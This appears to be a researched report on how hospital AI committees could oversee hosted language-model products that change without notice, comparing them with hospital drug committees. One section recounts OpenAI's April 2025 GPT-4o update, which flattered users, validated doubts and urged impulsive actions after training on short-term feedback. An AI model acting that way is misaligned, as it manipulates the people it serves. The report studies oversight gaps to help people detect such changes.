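# Can hospital review committees oversee general-purpose AI models that change without notice?

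## What is a hospital AI committee asked to oversee?

A hospital AI committee is a group of staff, usually a mix of clinicians, managers and technical people, that decides which AI tools the hospital may use, sets limits on them, and reviews them once they are running. Many of the older tools predict only one thing. Hospitals now also use products built on general-purpose models, which are large systems, trained mainly on text, that can summarise, translate, answer questions or draft letters. An outside company usually runs the model on its own computers and can change it at any time.

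Some proposals for AI committees borrow from the drug committee (formally the pharmacy and therapeutics committee), which decides which drugs a hospital's clinicians may use and how. Both committees approve products that someone else makes, restrict their use and monitor them afterwards, although a drug manufacturer cannot alter the tablets already on the pharmacy's shelves.

### One appointment, several companies

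An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from the conversation between a doctor and a patient. A phone or tablet on the desk records the visit, software transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, and it goes into the patient's record. Some scribes do more than draft notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists clinical coding, referral letters and suggested next steps among the possible functions.

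Several companies help produce that note. Microsoft's *healow drives a nearly 50% reduction in US clinician administrative burden* (2025), a marketing piece, describes one example. The software company healow sells a scribe, Sunoh.ai. The scribe uses Microsoft's speech recognition and then OpenAI's language models, which Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud. Hendry Regional Medical Center uses the scribe.

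In that chain the hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. Healow is the vendor, which sells the hospital the product. OpenAI is the developer, which trains the general-purpose model. Developers ordinarily host their own models, but here Microsoft hosts the model in its cloud. One organisation can also hold more than one role, as when a hospital buys directly from a developer. The hospital ordinarily has a contract with the vendor but not with the developer, which matters for oversight.

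The AI committee is part of the hospital that deploys the product, and for some AI scribes nobody else checks the product on the hospital's behalf. In July 2026, Great Britain's medicines and devices regulator decided that some scribes that only transcribe and summarise, for a clinician to review, are not medical devices. NHS England's letter about that decision, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), reminds hospital executives that their organisations remain responsible for safe use. Advice on how to meet that responsibility is easier to find than evidence of anyone doing so. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a review of 35 governance frameworks and describes working implementations as rare.

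### The layers of the served system

The committee approves "the scribe", but the note is written by the served system, meaning everything that shapes the answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a public model name as an address for a service that the provider assembles anew for each request. The parts of the served system have different owners.

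| Layer | What it does for the note | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training) | Supply the general ability to read a transcript and summarise it | Developer |
| System prompt (standing instructions sent with every request) | Tells the model what a note should contain, and in what order | Vendor; sometimes the developer adds its own |
| Filters | Block or cut off text that a classifier marks as unsafe | Developer, cloud host or vendor |
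| Retrieval | Fetches earlier notes or reference material for the model to read | Vendor; hospital, through the records it connects |
| Routing | Sends the request to a particular model or set of machines | Developer or cloud host; vendor, which picks the model |
| Settings | Control randomness, length and how long the model reasons | Vendor, within the developer's limits |
| Serving software and hardware | Run the model, sometimes at reduced numerical precision | Developer or cloud host |

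The hospital's own share is small. It may choose the note template, and its doctors may type extra instructions.

A change in any row can change the note. For instance, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service lacks, so the same model can behave differently depending on who hosts it. A consultation about self-harm or sexual assault contains the kind of language that content filters screen for. Settings can also disappear. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random the wording is. A vendor that had turned the temperature down to keep its notes consistent would lose that control when it moved to the new model.

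Developers have started to supply retrieval too. In November 2026 OpenAI released healthcare configurations of several models. Each configuration adds software for clinical questions and, when the model searches the web, a dedicated index of medical sources. If OpenAI revised the index, answers could change without any change to the model's weights.

An AI scribe's speech recognition runs before its other steps and is also a served system. OpenAI will shut down four of its transcription models in February 2027, and any scribe that relies on one of them will have to use a different model after that.

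Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance rules apply mainly to the weights, while many changes after release happen in the other layers. The weights are the part of the scribe that gets a name, a launch date and a published safety evaluation. A hospital committee could follow all of that closely and still miss the edit that altered the scribe's notes.

### Aliases and pinned snapshots

A vendor's software specifies a model by name in every request. The name may be an alias, which the model's developer can point to a newer version at any time, or a pinned snapshot, which the developer says will keep pointing to one version. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model that ChatGPT's paying subscribers currently get, and the company re-pointed it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A scribe that called chat-latest would have run on three new versions in under four months without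 its vendor changing any code. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

Aliases and pinned snapshots are easy to confuse by name. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5, from Claude's developer Anthropic, is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names between the two, according to its *Model IDs and versioning*. The older aliases typically switch to a new snapshot about a week after its release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, which advises customers to name a specific version in live products.

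On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the same choice is a setting. Whoever controls the deployment can have it upgrade as soon as a new default version appears, upgrade only when the current version is retired, or never upgrade automatically. Under the last option, the deployment stops working on the retirement date, so even a cautious vendor can only postpone a change. The vendor of a scribe like healow's would normally control this setting, and the committee would have to ask which option applies.

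Pinning a model version also does not fix everything that affects its output. Anthropic promises constant weights, but says on the same page that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word from the model's list of candidates) can change over time. It describes the effects as occasional and minor, and tells customers who notice odd behaviour on a stable model name that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. But "minor" is a judgement about customers in general. A difference that nobody writing advertising copy would notice could still matter in a hospital if it changed how a note records a dose.

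Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a dated snapshot fixes a model's public name, but the configuration behind that name can still change. Customers also have to take the provider's word for what stays fixed. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* covers the public documentation of 13 developers and hosting companies, none of which gave outsiders enough information to connect a published safety evaluation to the system customers use.

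A vendor can still change its product after the developer has pinned the model version. Healow updates Sunoh.ai every two weeks. If a vendor added one line to its system prompt asking for notes under 300 words, every note the product writes for the hospital would change from that day, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

### How a scribe differs from a sepsis score

Some hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program takes a fixed list of measurements, such as temperature, heart rate and blood results, and returns a number. If the number is above a chosen threshold, the program alerts a nurse. A committee can check how many of the patients who developed sepsis the program flagged, and how many of its alerts were false. The program may become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change, and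 doctors disagree about how to define sepsis. But the committee can repeat the same checks every year and compare the results.

A scribe turns whatever two people say into prose, and the number of errors found in prose depends heavily on who counts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI reviewers to look for errors in the resulting 565 notes, with two clinicians checking samples of the findings. The team told the reviewers to reject any alleged error if they could defend doing so. Under that strict rule, 31% of the notes still contained at least one failure. When the team reassessed the same alleged errors in a fifth of the notes under different standards, the share of those notes with at least one failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

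Some of the failures were clear errors rather than matters of taste, as when two of the products recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. Still, a committee can check a scribe against the accuracy figure in its approval a year later only if it also records the review standard and keeps to it. Research on scribes has mostly not tried to measure accuracy this way. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance* describes that literature as focused on efficiency and clinicians' experience, and cites a randomised trial with 238 physicians that noted occasional inaccuracies but had no systematic method for characterising them.

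The uses are open-ended too. A drug has indications, the conditions it is approved to treat, and a sepsis score has something close to one. A general-purpose model has none, and the vendor's product only partly supplies one. NHS England warns that generative products may gain new functions unintentionally, and that a doctor's typed instruction can take a scribe beyond its intended purpose, for example by asking for feedback on the doctor's own performance. In Great Britain, a product intended to support diagnosis is legally a medical device, so if an update led a scribe to start offering likely diagnoses, the hospital would have to ask whether it was still using the kind of product it had approved. NHS England expects hospitals to have a process for reviewing such changes.

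### What "silent" can mean

For a hospital, a silent update is a change to the served system that could alter its behaviour and that nobody tells the deployer about. Abraham and Bucknall instead define the term by whether the public can find out about the change. The difference matters when a system is supplied through a chain of companies, because a change can become public without staff on the ward hearing about it. People use "silent" for three situations that call for different remedies.

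Sometimes the developer changes something, such as a safety classifier or the hardware that handles requests, and discloses nothing. Researchers and users have documented unannounced changes, so neither the vendor nor the hospital could have passed on news of them.

Notice of a model change can also reach the vendor but not the hospital. OpenAI promises in *Deprecations* to email customers who are actively using a model that is about to retire. Microsoft gives customers at least two weeks' warning before a new version becomes the default, and emails retirement notices to the owners and contributors of the cloud subscription. For a scribe like Sunoh.ai, those people would normally work for the vendor. If the vendor does not forward the message, the hospital is as uninformed as if the developer had sent nothing. The hospital's contract could require the vendor to forward such notices, but that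 would not help when the developer sends none.

In the loosest sense, a silent update is one that the developer announces in public without saying what behaviour changed. If the notice reaches the hospital, the update is not strictly silent, but the committee may still learn little from it. The November entry for chat-latest says that the name now points to the newest ChatGPT model, but not how that model behaves differently. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say a little more about a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, which reached outside software as well as ChatGPT. They describe responses that are easier to read and less often overlong or full of bullet points. Such changes could affect the content of a clinical note as well as its style. A tidier note may no longer list the symptoms the patient denied having, and a committee could not tell from the announcement whether this had happened.

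Some notices are more useful. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that had degraded their image understanding, and advised anyone who used image inputs to rerun their evaluations. A hospital that received this notice would know which models and which kind of task to check.

### Four tests of meaningful oversight

A committee meaningfully oversees a hosted model if it can learn that the served system has changed, tell whether the change matters for its own patients, trace the cause, and act before the change does much harm. Suppose the scribe starts recording planned tests as completed, so that an ECG (heart tracing) the doctor meant to book appears in the note as done. Fox and colleagues found this error in their sample.

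The committee first has to learn that something has changed. It might find out from a notice, its own checks, or a puzzled cardiologist. The product itself may not show the change. None of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues examined gave a version identifier, so the researchers could label their notes with a date but not a version.

The committee also has to judge which changes matter, since most probably do not. A vendor that ships every two weeks produces about 26 releases a year for one product, not counting the developer's own changes, and no committee of busy clinicians will study them all. Which changes matter also depends on the hospital and the clinic. A fault in recording ECGs matters more in cardiology than in dermatology, and an update that improves the average note could still do worse with the accents of one hospital's patients.

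Tracing the cause of a fault tells the hospital whom to call. The developer may have released new weights, the vendor may have edited its prompt, or the host may have changed a setting. The cause may also be inside the hospital, such as a new template or a new group of doctors who dictate differently. If the committee guesses wrong, the vendor may reverse a harmless edit while the fault continues.

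Acting could mean limiting the scribe to some clinics, asking the vendor to restore an earlier version, or returning to typed notes. Speed matters because errors accumulate as the scribe is used. If a hospital produces 2,000 scribe notes a day and the fault puts a harmful error into one note in a thousand, each day of delay adds two harmful errors. A committee that reviewed the scribe once a quarter could find about 180. How much harm counts as "much" depends on the tool and on what the hospital would do without it. A hospital that can switch the scribe off tomorrow can act without knowing the cause, at least for a while. A hospital that has shortened its appointments because the scribe saves time will find it harder to switch off, and will need to know what went wrong before it can safely switch the scribe back on.

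## How often do hosted models change without notice?

Nobody outside the developers has a full count of unannounced changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring a rate in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. For more than four months, they sent a very short prompt every hour to 189 endpoints, each the address where one company serves one model. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words. These probabilities vary from one request to the next, but a lasting shift in their average means something in the served system has changed. The team found 37 likely changes on 29 of the endpoints.

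An endpoint at the hosting company Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year on average, and one at its competitor Chutes about 0.8 times. Azure, the cloud service behind healow's scribe, averaged 1.3, but that figure is based on two changes across four endpoints. At these rates, the model service behind a hospital's product would change about two to seven times in three years, not counting any changes the vendor made to its own prompt.

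That range is rough. The method needs the probabilities, and only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return them. Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so the count is a poor guide to closed models such as OpenAI's. The test also detects a new type of chip as readily as new weights, and it doesn't show whether the host had announced the change.

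### OpenAI's backend codes

Ristea and Mavroudis tracked system_fingerprint, a field that OpenAI attaches to some responses. It holds a short code for the backend configuration that handled the request, and OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers logged 69,600 responses from six model names, in batches of 100. They kept the prompt, random seed, account and internet address the same and set the temperature to zero, so any variation in the code had to come from OpenAI's side.

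| Model name requested | Type | Different codes seen | Share of responses with the commonest code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Pinned snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Pinned snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Pinned snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Pinned snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

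The most common code covers only 7% of responses, so the 223 codes most likely reflect many configurations running side by side, with each request landing on one of them, rather than 223 updates. The codes do carry some information. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, the version OpenAI says it points to, while the May and November snapshots shared none with any other name. But OpenAI has not published exactly what makes a code change, and Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes without comparing the answers. A changed code does not prove changed behaviour, because two machines with different software could return the same clinical note.

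Their result still suggests that the code would work poorly as a version number, because new codes appear too often for a hospital to investigate each one. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and left it out of its newer programming interface.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, measured the performance of one of the six names, the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. They gave it the same physics problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no upward or downward trend over the three months. The two studies cover different periods, so neither directly checks the other, but both are consistent with a pinned snapshot switching among many configurations while its average quality stays about the same.

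Tschisgale and Wulff did find daily and weekly swings around that stable average. These accounted for about 20% of the variation over time and moved the score by up to 0.14 between peak and trough. The researchers suspect that providers take shortcuts when their servers are busy. The evidence for the swings is weaker than the evidence for the stable average. It comes from one problem and one model, and the expected peak at 24 hours did not appear, which the researchers explain by a daily pattern that differs between weekdays and weekends. If the swings are real, a hospital that ran its checks on a Sunday night would be testing under different conditions from those in a Monday morning clinic.

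### Aliases and release notes

A vendor that calls a model by an alias should expect more frequent changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that deepseek-chat, an alias from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, went through ten documented releases in 19 months, or roughly one every two months. DeepSeek listed those releases publicly, so a vendor that read the notes would have known about them.

People affected by a model update do not always see the public notes about it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested several OpenAI models over 18 months on the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials. GPT-4's error varied by up to 9% from its own average, and GPT-4o's by up to 43%. The team traced the GPT-4o jump to a change at the endpoint on 20 November 2024. They call the update undocumented, but they cite an OpenAI page for it, and one of OpenAI's snapshots has the same date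 in its name, so OpenAI had probably announced the release. The team's results still changed within a day, and the same could easily happen to a hospital.

Eight of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined keep public release notes, and most of the eight use them to record launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) record changes in the behaviour of a version that customers already use, and two flag the changes relevant to safety.

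Outsiders also cannot connect a published safety evaluation to the system in service. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, the audit of seven developers and six hosts from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists three things they would need: a version number for the system the developer evaluated, a version number that customers can see in each response, and a clear statement of which changes lead to a new evaluation. None of the 13 companies publishes all three.

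The same researchers ran four small probes of live systems. In the first, they repeated prompts for 30 days with settings meant to produce the same answer every time, and behaviour still varied. In the second, they compared DeepSeek's V3 model across endpoints. In the third, they found that a single deployment could behave differently depending on the language of the question, which is relevant to hospitals that translate discharge instructions. In the fourth, they examined answers that steer a user towards something safer without refusing outright. They could not attribute the variation in any probe to a particular cause. The probes illustrate the problem but do not measure how common it is.

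### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI itself described the best-documented case of a harmful update. On 24 April 2025 it began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, and everyone had it by the next day. The name in the menu stayed the same, and OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the new version tried to please people not only by flattering them but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

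The cause lay in training. In the last stage, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the model shifts towards the kinds of answer that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

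Before the release, scores on stored test sets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could have held back the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

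VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how users quickly noticed a change in ChatGPT, with widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full rollback was complete about five days after the rollout began.

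That is fast, but OpenAI had advantages that a hospital lacks. It could draw on feedback from some 500 million weekly users, it knew when it had made the update, and it had the old version ready to restore. Both accounts concern ChatGPT, so an AI scribe that used a pinned snapshot may not have been affected. For hospitals whose staff use ChatGPT itself, the longer account also gives a sense of how often the model changes. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of its launch in May 2024.

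### Faults that Anthropic found late

In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped in the systems that serve Anthropic's Claude models. None involved a new model version, so pinning a version would not have helped customers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the first was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a wrong setting on one type of chip, which corrupted some output. The third was a bug in the software that prepares the model's calculations for those chips, and it affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

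Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident log, dates the routing error from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic explained the fault there on 9 September and thanked users, whose detailed reports had helped isolate it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. For most of that month, the company could not have warned a hospital even if a contract had required it to, because it did not yet know about the error. Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day. That statement is relevant to the rhythm Tschisgale and Wulff suspected, though their data came from an OpenAI model.

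In spring 2026 Anthropic received a second run of complaints, this time about Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product built around the model. The models that other companies reach through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. Anthropic's role here was like that of a scribe vendor, which also builds a product around a model.

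On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It told users in a dialog box, and reversed the change on 7 April after they objected. On 26 March it released an efficiency change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing. Engineers took more than a week to find it, and fixed it on 10 April.

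The third change closely resembles the hypothetical scribe vendor's request for notes under 300 words. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. Anthropic later removed prompt lines one by one, using a wider set of tests, and found a 3% drop on one test. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

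Anthropic had the source code, the logs and the model, but for weeks it could not distinguish the complaints from normal user feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. A scribe vendor that builds on another company's model would have less information, and the hospital would have even less. Published postmortems also undercount such faults because they cover only those that a company finds and chooses to write about.

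### Medical answers over time

Studies that ask a model the same questions months apart are easy to misread. The best-known early example, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, which many readers took as proof that the model was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and that the test tried to run those marks along with the code, so the programs themselves might have been good.

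The first draft of the paper also tested whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, but used only primes. On that test, a model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would seem to have lost a skill it never had. With non-primes included, the measured fall in GPT-4's accuracy was from 84% to 51%.

The objection about format is right about ability, but a format change can still cause problems for software that depends on the format. If a scribe's output goes straight into fixed fields in the patient record, a new kind of heading could put the allergies in the wrong field or drop them.

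The steepest decline reported in the medical literature is between model generations. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent 500 patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted how often the answers stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The rate fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 0.97% across four models from 2025. They queried all the models between February and April 2025, so they were comparing old and new products side by side. A customer would have seen this drop only if someone had moved them to a newer model.

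Aliases make such moves easy to miss. When the team asked three dated snapshots of GPT-4o to interpret mammograms, the disclaimer rate was 11.7% for the May 2024 version, 1.7% for August and zero for November. A vendor that had pinned the May version would have kept the disclaimers, but one that called the alias gpt-4o, which by 2026 pointed to the August version, would have lost most of them without changing its own code. Whether that counts as a regression depends on the reader, since a radiologist does not need the reminder but a patient reading an automated reply might.

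*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison of change under one name. The researchers selected "GPT-4" in ChatGPT in June 2023 and again in December 2024, and asked it the same 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam. Correct answers rose from 168 to 179 with multiple-choice options and from 130 to 156 without them. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the second gain, which would make it indistinguishable from chance. This must be an error, because the test they used cannot give a p-value much above 0.01 with those totals.

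Something improved, but nobody outside OpenAI can say what. The team asked each question only once, with web browsing on, and the exam papers were public, so ChatGPT may have looked up some answers. The researchers also couldn't find out which version they were using. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and a programming interface discloses which dated model snapshot its chatbot uses.

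A model's overall score can also stay about the same while its errors change. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how well GPT-4 identified events such as death, hospital admission and surgery from transcripts of calls to heart patients. On one hospital's calls, GPT-4 agreed with the human reference 87.5% of the time in September 2023, 83.4% in January 2024 and 87.3% in April 2025. Its sensitivity (the share of real events it caught) fell from 96.1% to 91.7% between the first and last tests, while its specificity (the share of non-events it correctly ruled out) went from 90.8% to 80.8% and then up to 97.5%. By the end it raised fewer false alarms but missed more events. A committee that compared only the first and last agreement figures would miss this change, so a single accuracy figure is a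 poor thing to monitor. The paper describes these as different versions of GPT-4, so it does not show that a model changed silently under a fixed name.

Smaller studies found both improvements and declines. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, ChatGPT's correct answers to 51 yes/no questions rose from 47 to 50 over 180 days, but its multiple-choice performance ended lower than it started. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Gemini changed its answer in seven of 12 scenarios over about 11 months, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to the guidelines and some were further away.

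Studies over shorter periods found less change, though their results varied. *AI in respiratory care* found no day-to-day trend across a week of questions to six chatbots. *Evaluation of the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots* found that ChatGPT's answers about dental injuries changed from one week to the next, while Gemini's did not change significantly. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a few answers out of a dozen could differ without any update to the model. These studies are better evidence for periodic rechecking than for any particular rate of change.

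### Harm to patients

The tests used physics problems, exam questions and stored recordings, and the postmortems describe users who were annoyed or misled. None of this evidence comes from tracking patients, so it cannot show how often silent updates have harmed people in hospitals.

To find out whether silent updates harm patients, a researcher would need the date of each update, the notes or answers from before and after it, and a record of what happened to the patients afterwards. The developer or vendor holds the dates, and the hospital holds the rest. Suppose an AI scribe began to record planned ECGs as completed, and one patient's heart condition went undiagnosed as a result. The incident report would probably name the doctor who signed the note and might name the scribe, but it could hardly name the version if the scribe displayed none, like those that Fox and colleagues examined.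 Doctors also correct many drafts before signing, so an update could double the number of errors in the drafts and have no effect on patients' outcomes, or one too small to distinguish from other causes of harm. A short list of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that silent updates are safe.

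## How do hospital drug committees work, and what have they caught?

American hospitals had drug committees long before they had AI to oversee. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), a professional body, publishes guidelines on how to run them. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021) traces the formulary back to drug lists that the military kept as early as the Revolutionary War. Hospitals adopted formularies more widely in the 1950s. In 1965 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began to require hospitals to have a formulary in order to be paid. That year the body that accredits hospitals, now the Joint Commission, began to require an active drug committee.

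Those rules came before there was much evidence that committees helped. Most formularies at the time were little more than lists of what the pharmacy stocked, and studies showing that a well-designed formulary had clinical or economic value emerged only in the 1980s. Virtually every US hospital now has a formulary and a committee to oversee it, according to *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making*. If an accreditor required AI committees, most hospitals could soon have a committee and a list of approved tools, but some might have nothing more.

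### From request to decision

A clinician who wants the hospital to stock a new drug applies to the committee. Under the ASHP guidelines, the clinician should complete the application without the manufacturer's involvement and disclose any financial ties to drug companies or insurers. The committee's voting members, who may include doctors, pharmacists, nurses and administrators, should disclose theirs too. Some hospitals keep people with conflicts of interest off the committee, while others let them discuss the drug concerned but not vote on it. The committee at UCSF, the University of California's health system in San Francisco, has 15 voting members who serve two-year terms.

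Before the meeting, someone writes a review of the drug in a standard format. Ciccarello and colleagues want pharmacists to play a central part in writing it. The writer should either cite evidence for each statement or present it as a conclusion from evidence, and should label opinion as opinion. The committee gives most weight to randomised trials and pooled analyses, but it can also use the hospital's own data on prescribing and outcomes. The guidelines advise committees to use manufacturers' dossiers on their drugs "with the utmost caution".

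That advice is harder for an AI committee to follow. A new drug usually comes with published trials and a regulator's assessment, so a pharmacist can write a decent review without opening the dossier. There is little independent evidence on AI scribes, and studies such as Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes start to go out of date with the next release.

The committee can revisit its decisions. New data on safety or cost should lead to an addendum to the original review, and a serious new safety concern may justify an expedited review. Committees also review whole classes of similar drugs at regular intervals. Ciccarello and colleagues suggest setting a reassessment date when a drug is approved, which an AI committee could easily do too.

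No list suits every patient, so the guidelines call for an exception process. A doctor might use it to get an unlisted drug for a patient who is allergic to the listed one or hasn't been helped by it. If doctors keep requesting the same unlisted drug, the committee may have chosen the wrong drug for the list, or doctors may be working around its decision.

Generic drugs largely skip this process. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, rates a generic as equivalent to the original, a hospital can start using it without a committee vote. The guidelines still recommend checking for names that staff could confuse, and looking more closely at drugs for which a small difference in dose matters. Biosimilars, which are close copies of medicines made from living cells, do go to the committee because they are not generic equivalents.

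The shortcut saves committees a lot of work, but it is safe only because a regulator has already assessed whether the two products are equivalent. Nobody issues an equivalence rating for a new snapshot of a general-purpose model, so a hospital that accepts the snapshot as "the same model, slightly better" is relying on the developer's opinion.

### Four ways to restrict a drug

A committee does not have to choose between welcoming a drug and banning it. Ciccarello and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction.

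| Restriction | How it works | Where it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By criteria | The patient must meet set conditions before the pharmacy dispenses the drug | Drugs in short supply |
| By specialty service | A particular service must approve each use, or only its doctors may order the drug | Chemotherapy, which a hospital may reserve for cancer specialists; antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria |
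| By place | Staff may give the drug only in certain areas | Muscle-paralysing drugs, which need the equipment and skills of an operating room or critical care unit |
| By a medical director's approval | A senior doctor, or a deputy, approves the individual request | Costly drugs that the committee thinks have little or no role in the hospital |

The hospital can enforce these rules because its drugs pass through a pharmacy. A pharmacist can decline to dispense a drug, and the electronic record can show the restriction to the doctor placing the order. An AI committee can write a similar list of restricted uses, but a doctor can use an AI scribe without going through anyone like a pharmacist.

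### Checking a drug after adoption

Committees follow up on drugs mainly through medication-use evaluations, which are structured reviews of how the hospital uses a drug and with what results. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend evaluating newly added drugs 6 to 12 months after approval, especially those that doctors could easily misuse or that could have serious side effects. Drugs that are expensive, heavily used or troublesome are also good candidates.

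Suppose a hospital adds a new blood thinner in January. In the autumn, a pharmacist pulls the records of 200 patients who received it and checks whether each had a suitable condition, the right dose for their kidney function and the blood tests that hospital policy requires. If 30 received too high a dose, the committee can change the order form, and the pharmacist can repeat the check the following year.

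The same 200 records would be nearly useless for finding out whether the drug causes heart attacks. Suppose about two of the patients would be expected to have a heart attack that year without the drug. If the drug doubles the risk, the pharmacist should find about four. But even if the drug had no effect, there would be about a one in seven chance of finding four or more, and a heart attack caused by the drug would look like any other. A medication-use evaluation is good at finding misuse of a sound product, but an unannounced update could leave an AI committee with a product that has become worse even though staff use it correctly.

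Voluntary reports of side effects have the same blind spot. Levine (2007), in *Testimony of Sharon Levine, M.D*, told a congressional subcommittee that at most 10% of adverse events reach the FDA, and that the agency does not know how many people took the drug. She was a senior doctor at Kaiser Permanente, which insures its members and runs its own hospitals and pharmacies. In her view, the system is especially weak at detecting when a drug modestly raises the rate of something common, such as a doubling of heart attacks. A problem like that harms far more people than a rare and striking side effect.

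### Vioxx

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a Merck painkiller in a class called COX-2 inhibitors, which companies marketed as gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen. In March 2000 Merck completed VIGOR, a large trial comparing a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen. The Vioxx group had less bleeding in the stomach and gut but four to five times as many heart attacks.

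The official response was slow. The FDA had the trial's findings by June 2000, but Vioxx's label did not change until April 2002, according to the chairman's opening statement in *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a 2004 Senate Finance Committee hearing. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

Kaiser had by then discouraged the use of Vioxx for years. *The Kaiser Permanente Approach for Implementing Quality, Outcomes Based Prescription Drug Use*, a set of slides by Wagner, Kaiser's director of drug use management, reproduces a score card that the Southern California region created in 2000. The doctor added up points for the patient's age, general health, rheumatoid arthritis, steroid use, past bleeding or ulcers, and past stomach trouble from painkillers. A 68-year-old in fair health with past stomach trouble from painkillers scored 17, and the card recommended an older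 drug. A 78-year-old in poor health with rheumatoid arthritis scored 21. Vioxx appeared among the options only for scores above 20, still marked as non-formulary, and only for patients without heart failure, high blood pressure or swollen limbs.

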